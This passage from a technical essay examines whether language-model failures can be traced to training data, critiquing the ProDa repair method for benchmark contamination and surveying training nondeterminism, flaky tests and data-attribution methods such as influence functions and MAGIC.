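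To separate the effect of diagnosis from the effect of more data, Pan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on data from three other methods (Alpaca, EasyDataset and DataFlow), using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples per discipline from each. With 1,000 per discipline, the repaired version of ProDa scored 68.72%, slightly above the other methods' best score at any size (68.12%, for Alpaca with 2,000). With 5,000, ProDa scored 72.11% and the best of the other methods scored 56.18%.

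The gap of almost 16 points comes more from the other methods' decline than from ProDa's improvement. ProDa leads their best result at any size by four points. Its score was lower, at 70.79%, for the main model with 10,000 examples per discipline. More importantly, ProDa had access to the list of test items the model had failed when it wrote the repairs, and the other methods did not. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the diagnoses helped or whether any examples written around the failed items would have done as well.

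### What the diagnosis traces

The prompts in Pan and colleagues' appendix undermine the strongest version of ProDa's claim that failures are traceable to the data, because the diagnosing model receives no training examples. It receives the question, the correct answer, the fine-tuned model's answer, the question type, the subject and the chain's identification number.

This matters because Pan and colleagues define the two categories by what is in the training data. A concept gap means that the data cover a concept or relation too thinly. A reasoning deficit means that they cover the pieces adequately but not how they fit together. A model that never sees the data cannot check either condition. It can only judge what kind of mistake the answer looks like, so any conclusion it draws about the data is an assumption.

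To trace the Fresnel failure to the training data, one would look up the first-round examples about the uncancelled zone and find that there were none, or that one of them was wrong. ProDa's labels should make this easy, since each training example lists the relations and concepts it came from. Pan and colleagues don't report doing this, and they don't report whether concepts behind failed items had fewer training examples than concepts behind passed ones, which would be a simple test of the whole idea. The more precise diagnosis in their case study could have come from the test item's own labels, which identify the chain behind the question whether or not the training data were deficient.

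The data must have some gaps. Physics had 16,535 relations but only 10,000 first-round examples, 6,000 of which were open-ended questions about one relation each, so many relations probably had no example of their own. But nothing in the results connects those gaps to the items the models failed.

The quality of the diagnoses is uncertain. For a failed question about the equilibrium of a curved rod, the recommendation was to train the model on "multi-step problems", which would fit almost any reasoning error. Of the 4,804 failures in the report for Qwen2.5-7B, 1,509 are classed as concept gaps, 3,093 as reasoning deficits, and 202 as neither. Pan and colleagues do not report how often the diagnoses are right.

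ProDa is better suited to filling gaps in the training data than to correcting wrong examples, because no step searches the first-round data for mistakes. The replay rule may remove some mistakes by accident. Replayed examples must concern different relations from the repairs, so a wrong first-round example about a repaired relation would be left out of the second training set.

That would help only if the second round starts from the original model, and Pan and colleagues contradict themselves on this. According to their results section, they trained the first-round model further on the original data plus the repairs. According to their methods section, they went back to the original model and trained it on repairs and replayed examples, with the total held at 160,000. Going back to the original model resembles rebuilding a program from corrected source code. Training the first-round model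 further is more like patching the finished program, and it also gives the model at least twice as much training, which could raise its score even if the repairs were no better than the original examples.

### Repairs written around the test

ProDa's reuse of its benchmark can be riskier than a programmer's usual practice of rerunning a failed test after fixing the code. Fixing `sum_to` meant changing a general rule, whereas fine-tuning on 20 examples about one question may teach the model little beyond that question. Programmers face the same danger when a repair makes the tests pass but fixes nothing else.

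In the second round for Qwen2.5-7B, such material makes up 96,080 of the 160,000 training examples, or 60%. The paper does not state this total, which comes from applying its rule of 20 examples per error to 4,804 failures. (If the 202 failures without a category received no repairs, the total is about 92,000.) Pan and colleagues then scored the repaired model on the same 14,072 items, so the failed items were no longer held out.

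The two published rules cannot both be right for Llama. It failed about 9,800 items in the first round, and 20 examples for each would come to 196,000, which is more than the whole second-round training set and leaves no room for replay. Pan and colleagues must have done something different for Llama, the model with the largest gain.

The separation between tests and training data also weakens in the second round. First-round examples came only from relations and concepts, but the repairs for a reasoning deficit are built on the failed test item's own reasoning chain. These repair examples show the model how to join the links, which it previously had to do itself.

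Some of the improvement may come from practice with the answer format. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 4,804 failures, 4,787 were on items classed as multiple-choice rather than single-choice. The first-round data contained 10,881 examples in the format with several correct options, about 7% of the total. Among the repairs, the share is 30%. If the replayed examples had the same mix as the first round, the second training set contained about 33,000 examples in that format. The answers in the repairs also begin with the correct letters on their own line, as the benchmark requires.

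The scoring makes this kind of practice valuable. An answer with one option too many gets no credit, and a random choice among the 15 possible sets of options is right less than 7% of the time. In both errors that Pan and colleagues print in the diagnostic report, the model selected all four options when three were correct. A model could gain several points by learning to select fewer options, without learning any optics. Llama's recovery from 30.35% shows how much the format can matter.

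However, the modest size of most gains counts against the crudest explanation, that the repairs gave the models the answers. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by 694 items. If no correct answer was lost, the repair fixed 694 of the 4,804 failures, or about one in seven, even though 20 examples were written for each failure. If some correct answers were lost, it fixed more, but Pan and colleagues do not report how many items changed in each direction. A model that had memorised the answers should have done far better. Still, by the standards of software engineering, a bug fix that leaves most of the failing tests failing is a poor one.

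Holding back some of ProDa-16's own items would reduce the problem but might not remove it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on items that matched test questions in content but not in wording. Scores rose on both the matched and unmatched questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that were only about similar topics produced no such gain. Some of ProDa's repairs may be close enough to the failed questions to have this effect, especially those that explain why a particular answer is wrong. A convincing test would need questions on the same subjects from a different source.

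MMLU and C-Eval come closest to that. Between the first and second rounds, the median rise was 0.95 points on MMLU and 0.69 on C-Eval. The repaired models' median gain over the original models was 0.27 points on MMLU and 0.21 on C-Eval. These gains are small next to 3.72 points on ProDa-16. The comparison is rough, since Pan and colleagues chose these tests to detect damage and the questions cover other material. MMLU's astronomy section would have been useful here, but the 12 sections they used did not include it.

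Four further experiments would show how much of the gain comes from diagnosis:

- Set aside half of the chains in each discipline, write repairs only for failures in the other half and score both halves.
- Give each failed item the diagnosis that belongs to a different item. If the gain survives, the content of the diagnosis did not matter.
- Write the same number of examples, in the same formats, for concepts chosen at random.
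- Train each version several times with different seeds.

Pan and colleagues report none of these. They removed chance from the testing by making the model always choose its most probable answer, but each score still comes from a single training run. Qwen3-14B's gain of 0.77 points is about 108 of 14,072 questions, and without repeated runs we can't tell whether training a second time on the first-round data would have raised the score as much.

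### Repair without tracing

The best defence of ProDa is that engineers can repair a model's failure without tracing it to the data that caused it. A teacher who sees a student confuse two ideas can explain the difference without knowing which lesson caused the confusion. Likewise, an engineer can use a shared specification to identify what a failed question was about and find correct facts for new examples, whatever the old examples contained. On this view, the claim about tracing is an overstatement, but the method could still be a good way to decide what data to write next.

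Better-controlled experiments support this weaker claim. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses a model's weaknesses using grading criteria, such as whether a legal answer cites the controlling statute. CRAFT turns 20,443 pairs of questions and criteria into descriptions of skills, groups them into a tree and finds the branches where a model fails most often. A language model then writes training questions for those branches. The method does not examine the model's earlier training data, so it does not try to trace a failure to its source.

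Gupta and colleagues compared models trained on about 1,000 such examples with models trained on the same number of examples generated from randomly chosen questions in the same field. They tested them on 13 finance and law benchmarks that were not used in the diagnosis and had different question formats. The targeted data gave a higher average for all four models in both fields, by 0.3 to 8.4 points. Four of the eight differences were 1.4 points or less, small enough that variation between repeated answers from the same model could account for some of them. Results on individual benchmarks were uneven, and Qwen3-8B scored 36.5 on one financial test after training on the targeted data but 48.8 after training on the data from random questions.

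In seven of the eight cases, CRAFT also did better on average than *EvalTree* (2025), an earlier method that groups whole questions rather than grading criteria. In EvalTree's experiments, training on data aimed at a model's weaknesses worked better than training on data generated from a general description of the benchmark, again on a separate test set. It also worked slightly better than training on the questions used for the diagnosis.

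These results are good evidence for the prediction that examples chosen in response to failures help more than examples chosen without looking at the failures, but only for broad skills, not for single test items. CRAFT selects a weak branch only if it has more than 30 grading criteria, whereas ProDa writes a separate set of repairs for every wrong answer.

Generating training data from one wrong answer at a time may be a mistake. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, warn that a language model given a single failure tends to produce examples with the same structure and reasoning in slightly different words. Their system, Forge, groups failures by mechanism before generating data. For example, an AI agent asked to follow certain artists on Spotify missed one because it looked only at the first page of results. It later accepted only two of ten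 payment requests on Venmo for the same reason. Forge classified both failures as incomplete search and wrote new tasks about the shared mistake.

Forge also generates cases in which the obvious correction would be wrong. One program lost a point for answering "Michael J. Fox" when the answer key had the actor's full name, Michael Andrew Fox. Forge then generated some questions that call for a full name and others that call for a professional name, so that the program would not learn to give full names everywhere. ProDa's concept-gap prompt serves a similar purpose by requiring contrasts with related concepts. But Forge keeps its test questions out of the loop entirely. Yuan and Qian mainly use the generated data to improve prompts, but in three comparisons where they trained a model's weights by reinforcement learning, adding the data raised scores by 4 to 8 points.

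It is also uncertain whether more cycles would keep helping, and Pan and colleagues report only one. In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents each tried to improve a fixed model on six benchmarks by diagnosing its failures, writing training data and studying the results. The agents could see how the model failed, but the rules barred them from training it on test material. In 14 of the 24 searches, a later attempt beat the first valid one. But of the 23 searches that continued after their best result, 18 ended with a worse attempt and the other five only equalled the best. Meng and colleagues found that the causes included wrong diagnoses and training data that did not match the behaviour the model needed.

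As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of ProDa or a detailed response to it. The evidence for targeted data is stronger than the evidence for ProDa in particular, but both have the same weakness. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a trained model's scores varied when it answered the same questions again, not how much they would vary if the model were retrained on the same data.

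## Whether the same data produces the same failure

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model and it gets a question about diffraction wrong. Before searching for the training examples responsible, the engineer needs to know whether another model trained on the same data would also get it wrong. If not, the failure depends partly on chance in the training run, and a right answer after the next repair may also be due to chance.

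### Three meanings of "deterministic"

People who call training deterministic may mean any of three things:

- Repeating an identical run, with the same data, seed and hardware, gives identical weights.
- Changing only the seed leaves the same questions failing.
- Making a small edit to the data leaves the same questions failing, provided the edit has nothing to do with them.

The one-weight model from earlier shows how identical runs can agree and still mislead. Suppose the training data also includes a third example, C, which is about another subject and doesn't change the weight *w*, and that the model answers a certain question correctly only if *w* ends above 1.5. With one seed, the training program shuffles the examples into the order B, C, A. The weight then ends at 1.25 and the answer is wrong every time the engineer repeats the run. With another seed, the order is A, C, B, the weight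 ends at 1.75, and the answer is right.

The engineer then goes back to the original seed and removes C. With only two examples to shuffle, the program puts them in the order A, B and gives the right answer. Removing C appears to have fixed the failure, although C had no bearing on it. Repeating both runs will give the same results and seem to confirm the wrong conclusion.

Debugging requires failures that persist after irrelevant edits to the data, because each step of a search such as delta debugging edits the data and then compares the model's answers. Getting identical weights from repeated runs doesn't guarantee this. It also isn't necessary, since two models with different weights can fail the same question. Changing the seed is a convenient check because it reorders the examples much as an edit does.

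### Flaky tests in ordinary software

Software meets this condition only partly. Some bugs, called heisenbugs after the physicist Werner Heisenberg, disappear when a programmer examines them. For example, if two parts of a program run at the same time and the result depends on which finishes first, adding a line that prints the program's state can slow one part enough to change the result.

Tests can be unreliable in the same way. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because of timing or a network fault. Regression testing assumes this doesn't happen, as Ziftci and Cavalcanti of Google point out. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at the company gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved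 about 84% of the time.

Even a low rate of flakiness can cause a lot of trouble, because large projects run many tests and most changes break nothing. According to GitLab's *Flaky tests management and processes*, the software company had classed only 1.99% of its tests as flaky by March 2024, but flaky tests contributed to at least 30% of the failures on its main line of code each month.

Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, studied automated builds in 1,960 Java projects. Developers reran 52,610 of the builds, and in 67.73% of these, at least one part both passed and failed on the same code. Developers mostly rerun builds they already suspect, so this rate is a poor estimate for builds in general. These flaky builds were only about 0.7% of all builds in the study, though others probably went unnoticed because nobody reran them.

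The usual remedy is to run the test again. Google let programmers mark a test as flaky, so that it counted as failing only after three failures in a row. Micco notes that a real breakage in a 15-minute test then takes 45 minutes to show up. Another remedy is quarantine, in which a test that fails too erratically can't block a release until somebody repairs it. Quarantine lets work continue but can hide a real fault. Atlassian's *Taming test flakiness* describes a system that uses a test's history to calculate how likely it is to be flaky, and returns quarantined tests to service after they have run reliably for a period.

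Rerunning a test cannot completely rule out flakiness. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) describes running tests 10,000 times, yet warns that rare cases might have been missed. A test that fails once in 10,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000. But programmers can often find the cause of flakiness and remove it. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of the flaky tests studied belonged to groups that tended to fail together. These groups averaged 13.5 tests each, so one repair may fix many tests.

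### Why two training runs differ

The seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. It may also determine which parts of the network the program ignores at each step, in a technique called dropout.

The seed does not control the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order can change the total. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Models train on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among thousands of parallel units. Unless the software fixes the order, the partial sums can combine in a different order on each run.

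Differences this small can grow during training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed. Pairs of models with different starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of the test images, and pairs that differed only in low-level arithmetic disagreed on 10.5%. Changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent produced nearly as much variation. Two models that differed only by this change had accuracies of 31% and 41% after three passes through the data, but both ended at about 90%.

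These classifiers started from random weights. Fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights, is usually more stable. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) took two identical networks, slightly altered one, and trained both in the same way with all randomness removed. When the networks started from random weights, altering a single weight early on was enough to make them reach different solutions. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, though stability varied a good deal between tasks, and longer pretraining made some language models less stable.

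One of Kwok and colleagues' alterations imitated an extra training step on a random batch, which is close to adding a few irrelevant examples. They measured how much the loss rises along a straight line between the two networks' weights, but not which questions each network fails. Few studies appear to have directly measured how an irrelevant edit to the data changes a language model's failures.

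Fixing the random seed sometimes does little to make training results repeatable. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three fine-tuning runs with the same seed still varied because the software did not add numbers in a fixed order. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, compared with 0.25 for six runs with different seeds. In *LODESTAR* (2026), by contrast, repeating a run with the same seed changed the average score by 0.0010, while scores from different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0054.

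### Making a run repeat exactly

Most training software has a slower, deterministic mode that makes a run repeat exactly on the same machine. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry, although it can slow one widely used routine by up to 37.9%.

Getting the same result on different hardware is harder. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights in *OPEN-1B*. Anyone can recompute any training step on another type of GPU or an ordinary processor and match the result to the last bit. To make this possible, they fixed the order of every sum and made all machines follow the same rounding rules. They also replaced the manufacturers' random-number generators, which produce different numbers from the same seed, and arranged the training data in an order that does not depend on the number of GPUs. Training was about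 five times slower than with standard optimised software.

A finished model's output can also vary from one test to the next, even if the model always chooses its most probable token. Servers process several prompts together, and the number of prompts affects the order in which they add numbers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab removed this effect in September 2025 and got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B. The first version reduced the system's throughput by about 61.5%, and another team later cut the loss to about 34%. Outputs also depend on how many GPUs the model is split across, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a way to prevent this.

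Engineers can therefore repeat a run exactly if they accept the trade-offs, but an irrelevant edit to the data can still change the result. Open-1B's training program joins documents end to end and cuts the text into windows of 4,097 tokens. Removing one document would shift the boundaries of all later windows, so the model would train on differently cut text. An engineer could avoid the shift by leaving the document in place and ignoring its loss. The weights would still change slightly, and that change might or might not grow as training continued.

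### How much the answers vary

Total scores usually vary less between seeds than individual answers do. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 small language models pretrained on the same text, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. At each size the seeds gave similar accuracy, except for two of the largest models, whose loss had jumped during training.

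The individual answers agreed much less. On two science benchmarks, agreement between seeds settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they agree by chance on 25% of the questions, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

Larger models may vary less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in pretraining, while smaller ones never did. Predictions were less consistent for rare words and content words than for common words and grammatical ones. This inconsistency could make a model's knowledge of a specialised subject harder to debug.

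For fine-tuning, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. When each question has only two possible answers, their figures also show how often one model's failure recurs in a model with another seed, as in these four tasks:

| Task | Average accuracy | Questions that two seeds answer alike | Failures that recur with another seed |
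|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 85.1% | 94.8% | 83% |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | 68.4% | 79.1% | 67% |
| MultiRC (whether an answer about a passage is right) | 79.0% | 76.2% | 43% |
| COPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect) | 73.2% | 67.6% | 40% |

BoolQ looks suitable for debugging. On COPA, about 27% of failures would recur even if each model failed at random, so a recurrence rate of 40% is not much better. Average accuracy does not reflect this problem, since it is higher for COPA than for WiC.

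A newer and larger model gave similar results. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights to pick which of three statements matched a photograph. Each trained model got about 40 of the 1,000 test items wrong, and two models that differed only in seed gave different answers on 16 to 32 items. Nine models, trained with three seeds on each of three sizes of training set, all missed the same 18 items, so fewer than half of a typical model's failures appeared in every run.

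Results from a single seed can be misleading, as Hoque and Hossain's original runs show. With seed 42, errors fell from 49 to 39 to 35 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 2,348 to 2,600 examples. The drop from 49 to 39 was statistically significant by the usual calculation, which accounts for chance in the choice of test items but not in training. But with three new seeds, the average was about 40 errors at every size, so the extra examples probably had no effect.

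Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, lost more work to a mistake of this kind. They fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, saw no improvement in accuracy, blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Later they trained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of the data they had measured. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. Someone who saw only the second model would have searched the training data for bad logic examples.

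A real fault in the data may also produce a failure in only some runs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama-2 on data in which 40% of the labels were wrong. Performance was unharmed with one seed, fell by 11% with another, and collapsed with a third. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness after training on the same data, depending on the seed.

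Some fine-tuning is much more stable. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), four seeds gave accuracies between 86.8% and 86.9% with the full training set, though scores varied more with only a fifth of the data. But more data does not guarantee stability. Across Zhou and colleagues' tasks, training set size and agreement between seeds had a correlation of only 0.41.

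### Pass and fail as rates

An engineer can still debug a failure that comes and goes, but must then treat a benchmark item as having a failure rate, and a repair as something that lowers the rate. The number of retrainings needed for each version of the data is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates before and after the repair. The *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual 5% significance level (the risk of seeing a difference where none exists) and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real one). If a repair lowers the failure rate from 60% to 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94.2, so the engineer needs 95 retrainings of each version. At four hours each, the 190 runs would take almost 32 days.

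Large effects need far fewer retrainings to detect. For a fall from 90% to 10%, the formula gives three retrainings per version, which is too few for the approximation to be reliable. An exact calculation gives seven per version, or 14 runs in total, which take a little over two days.

Total scores also need repeated runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated from the variation they had seen that, at 90% power, they would need about 11 seeds per version to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. They could not run that many seeds in either case. ProDa's median gain was 3.72 points with one run per version, though its scores may vary less than theirs.

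In mutation testing, programmers put small faults into a program to check whether its tests detect them. In ordinary software, one failed test is enough to count a fault as detected. Gunel Jahangirova and Paolo Tonella argued in 2020 that this rule does not work for neural networks, because retraining an unaltered network also changes its results. They proposed training the original and faulty versions several times each, and counting the fault as detected only if the difference in accuracy is statistically significant and reasonably large.

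Engineers at Amazon now use a similar rule to look for faults in training software. *PLUMBLINE* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the gradients from one training step with those from a trusted program. The system first measures how much the gradients vary without any fault, and reports a failure only if the error is more than four times that variation. In the cases the paper examines, this threshold falls narrowly between the runs with no known defect, which reached at most 3.44 times the normal variation, and the defective runs that failed the check, which reached at least 4.35 times.

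Testing many benchmark items at once can also produce false alarms. An engineer can use the same retrainings to test every item, but at 5% significance a repair that did nothing could still appear to change about 700 of ProDa-16's 14,072 items. Micco described the same problem at Google, but here each false alarm would be much more expensive to check.

One practical approach is to train several models on the same data before debugging and start with the items that all of them fail. This reduces the risk of tracing a failure that the next run won't repeat, using attribution scores that may also change between runs. The filter is loose, since an item that fails in five runs out of five could still have a true failure rate as low as 55%. Setting the other items aside can also hide a real fault, as quarantining a flaky test can. For example, a training set with 40% of its labels wrong harmed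 Llama-2 under some seeds but not others, so an engineer who followed this rule could have set aside the failures it caused.

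## Estimating which training examples caused an output

After finding a failure that recurs from run to run, an engineer still has to find the training examples that caused it. Programmers can easily narrow the search for a bug by using a record of which lines of code each test ran. Training leaves no comparable record, so researchers use calculus to estimate each example's effect.

### Ranking lines by the tests that ran them

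Most tests run only some of a program's lines, and standard tools can record which ones. A line is suspicious if failing tests run it often and passing tests run it rarely. *FDG* (2021) gives one of the most widely studied formulas for scoring lines in this way, the Ochiai formula:

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{e_f}{\sqrt{(e_f + n_f)(e_f + e_p)}}$$

In the Ochiai formula, *e*_f is the number of failing tests that ran the line, *n*_f is the number of failing tests that did not, and *e*_p is the number of passing tests that ran it. A line scores 1 if every failing test ran it and no passing test did. In the experiments that *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) surveys, Ochiai was more effective than other ranking formulas.

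Suppose a program calculates postage and has four tests. Tests 3 and 4, which both involve heavy parcels, fail:

| What the line does | Test 1 (passes) | Test 2 (passes) | Test 3 (fails) | Test 4 (fails) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the basic price | ran | ran | ran | ran | 0.71 |
| Adds a charge for heavy parcels | | | ran | ran | 1.00 |
| Subtracts a members' discount | ran | | ran | | 0.50 |
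| Adds a charge for delivery abroad | | ran | | | 0.00 |

The programmer would check the heavy-parcel line first. But the scores only measure correlation, so the highest-scoring line may not contain the fault. In `sum_to`, the passing test for 0 and the failing test for 4 both ran the faulty `for` line, which therefore scores 0.71. Only the failing test ran the correct line inside the loop, so that line scores 1. A programmer who checked that line first would still see the fault on the line above.

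The scores also depend on a complete record. *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025) points out that a test stops at its first failed check, so any code it would have run afterwards scores 0 if no other test reaches it.

This method doesn't work for training data because every example changed the weights that the model uses for every answer, so in effect every example "ran" in every test. After ProDa's first round, Qwen2.5-7B failed 4,804 of 14,072 benchmark items, so the Ochiai formula would give each of the 160,000 training examples the same score, 0.58. The engineer needs to know how much each example affected the failed answers.

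### Leave-one-out effects and influence functions

The most direct measure is the leave-one-out effect. To find it, the engineer retrains the model without one example and compares the two models' losses on the question. If the loss rises, the example was helping, and if it falls, the example was hurting. Measuring this for all 160,000 examples would take the 73 years of retraining calculated earlier.

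An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. The derivation that Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, review comes down to five steps:

1. Assume that training has found the weights *θ̂* with the lowest average loss over all *n* examples. At the lowest point the slope is zero.
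2. Each example *z* supplies 1/*n* of that average, so removing it subtracts (1/*n*)*L*(*z*, *θ*).
3. After the subtraction, the slope at *θ̂* is no longer zero. It is now −(1/*n*)∇*L*(*z*, *θ̂*).
4. The weights have to move until the slope is zero again. If the slope changes quickly from place to place, a short move is enough. The Hessian, *H*, is the table of numbers that describes this curvature, and dividing by it gives the size of the move:

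$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

5. To get the change in the loss on a question *q*, multiply the move by the slope of that loss:

$$\Delta L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Suppose the model is a single number, *θ*, and the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on each number *z* is ½(*θ* − *z*)², so the average loss is lowest when *θ* is the mean, 4. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will shift *θ* by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The actual shift is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

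The prediction is too small because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset. Removing one of the four numbers also removes a quarter of the curvature, so the actual effect is −1.5 divided by 0.75, or −2. The formula underestimates the other three numbers' effects by the same factor, so it still ranks all four correctly. With 160,000 numbers, the error would be negligible.

The same formula with its sign reversed estimates the effect of adding an example. For a second 10, it predicts a shift of +1.5, and the true shift is +1.2. An engineer who suspects that the training data is missing something could therefore score candidate examples before training on them, though someone still has to write them.

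### What breaks in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training ends at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero and the loss curves upwards in every direction. Engineers usually stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, so the slope is not zero. The loss of a deep network is also almost flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, dividing by the curvature turns a slope of 1 into a move of 1,000.

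The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature. With damping of 0.1, the same slope gives a move of about 10. Many methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix that never has negative curvature.

These changes make the formula usable but alter what it estimates. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes a finding by Juhan Bae and colleagues that practical influence functions can measure something other than the leave-one-out effect. Roughly, the functions estimate how the model would change if an example were removed but the model also had to stay close to its current weights and predictions. An influence score can therefore estimate that change accurately and still mislead an engineer who plans to delete the example and retrain.

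The Hessian is also far too large to store. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with seven billion weights it would have about 49 billion billion entries. Researchers use approximations that keep different amounts of the curvature:

- Gradient similarity ignores curvature. It compares the gradient of the training example with the gradient of the question, on the reasoning that if they point the same way, a step that lowers one loss will lower the other.
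- TrackStar compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and estimates the curvature from how those numbers vary together. An engineer can store the compressed gradients and reuse them for new questions, which makes the method practical for very large datasets.
- K-FAC handles each layer separately and describes its curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a block of 16.8 million weights, the full matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, and the two small ones have 34 million between them. A refinement called EK-FAC makes another pass through the data to correct the result.

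### Checking the estimates by retraining

Removing one example from a large dataset usually changes too little to measure, so researchers check their scores on groups. The standard test gives the linear datamodeling score, or LDS:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out, say, 1% of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the question.
3. Predict each of those losses by adding up the scores of the examples left out.
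4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual losses, and average it over many questions.

An LDS of 1 means that the scores put the retrained models in the right order, and an LDS of 0 means that they do no better than chance. Randomness in training lowers the LDS even for a perfect method. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers therefore commonly train five or more models per subset and average them.

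A high linear datamodeling score (LDS) doesn't guarantee a successful repair. The test measures losses, but an engineer usually wants the model to give a different answer, and a small fall in loss may not change the answer. The test also removes examples at random instead of removing those with the highest attribution scores, as an engineer would.

### Differentiating through the whole run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) treat the entire training run as one calculation and work out how its result would change if an example counted for slightly less, without assuming that training ended at a minimum of the loss. This change is well defined only if the same data always give the same model, so they fix the seed, the order of the examples and every other source of randomness. Their scores therefore describe one particular model, not the average effect across newly trained models.

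In the one-weight model from earlier, example A pulls the weight *w* from 0 halfway to 1, and example B then pulls it halfway to 3. To see how the method works there, multiply A's step by *a* and B's step by *b*, both of which are normally 1. The final weight is

$$w = 0.5a + 0.5b\,(3 - 0.5a) = 0.5a + 1.5b - 0.25ab$$

which gives 1.75 when *a* and *b* are both 1. The derivative is 0.25 with respect to *a* and 1.25 with respect to *b*. The method therefore predicts that removing A will lower the final weight by 0.25 and removing B will lower it by 1.25, and both predictions are exactly right. For removing both, it adds the two effects and predicts a fall of 1.5. The true fall is 1.75, because the sum leaves out the interaction between A and B.

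If the model instead trains on B first and then A, the final weight becomes 1.5*b* + 0.5*a*(1 − 1.5*b*), and the derivative with respect to *a* is −0.25. Removing A would now raise the final weight. A therefore has opposite effects in two runs that differ only in the order of the examples, and each score is correct for its own run.

For a real model, the program saves the state of training as it goes. It then works backwards from the model's loss on the question, adding up what each example contributed at each step. The training has to be "smooth", which means that doubling a small change to an example's importance roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training set-ups are not smooth, so an engineer may have to adjust them. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps first was often enough to make the rest of training smooth, but the method then can't estimate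 the effect of the data used in those first steps.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best older method. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the older methods did no better than chance. The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat because the retrained models kept the original run's randomness, whereas the older methods aim to predict an average over runs. MAGIC became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, as expected if examples interact.

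Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, wrote their own version of MAGIC and got much the same result. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, and checked the scores against 400 retrained models:

| Method | How it treats training | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.387 |
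| EK-FAC | Uses only the finished model | 0.257 |
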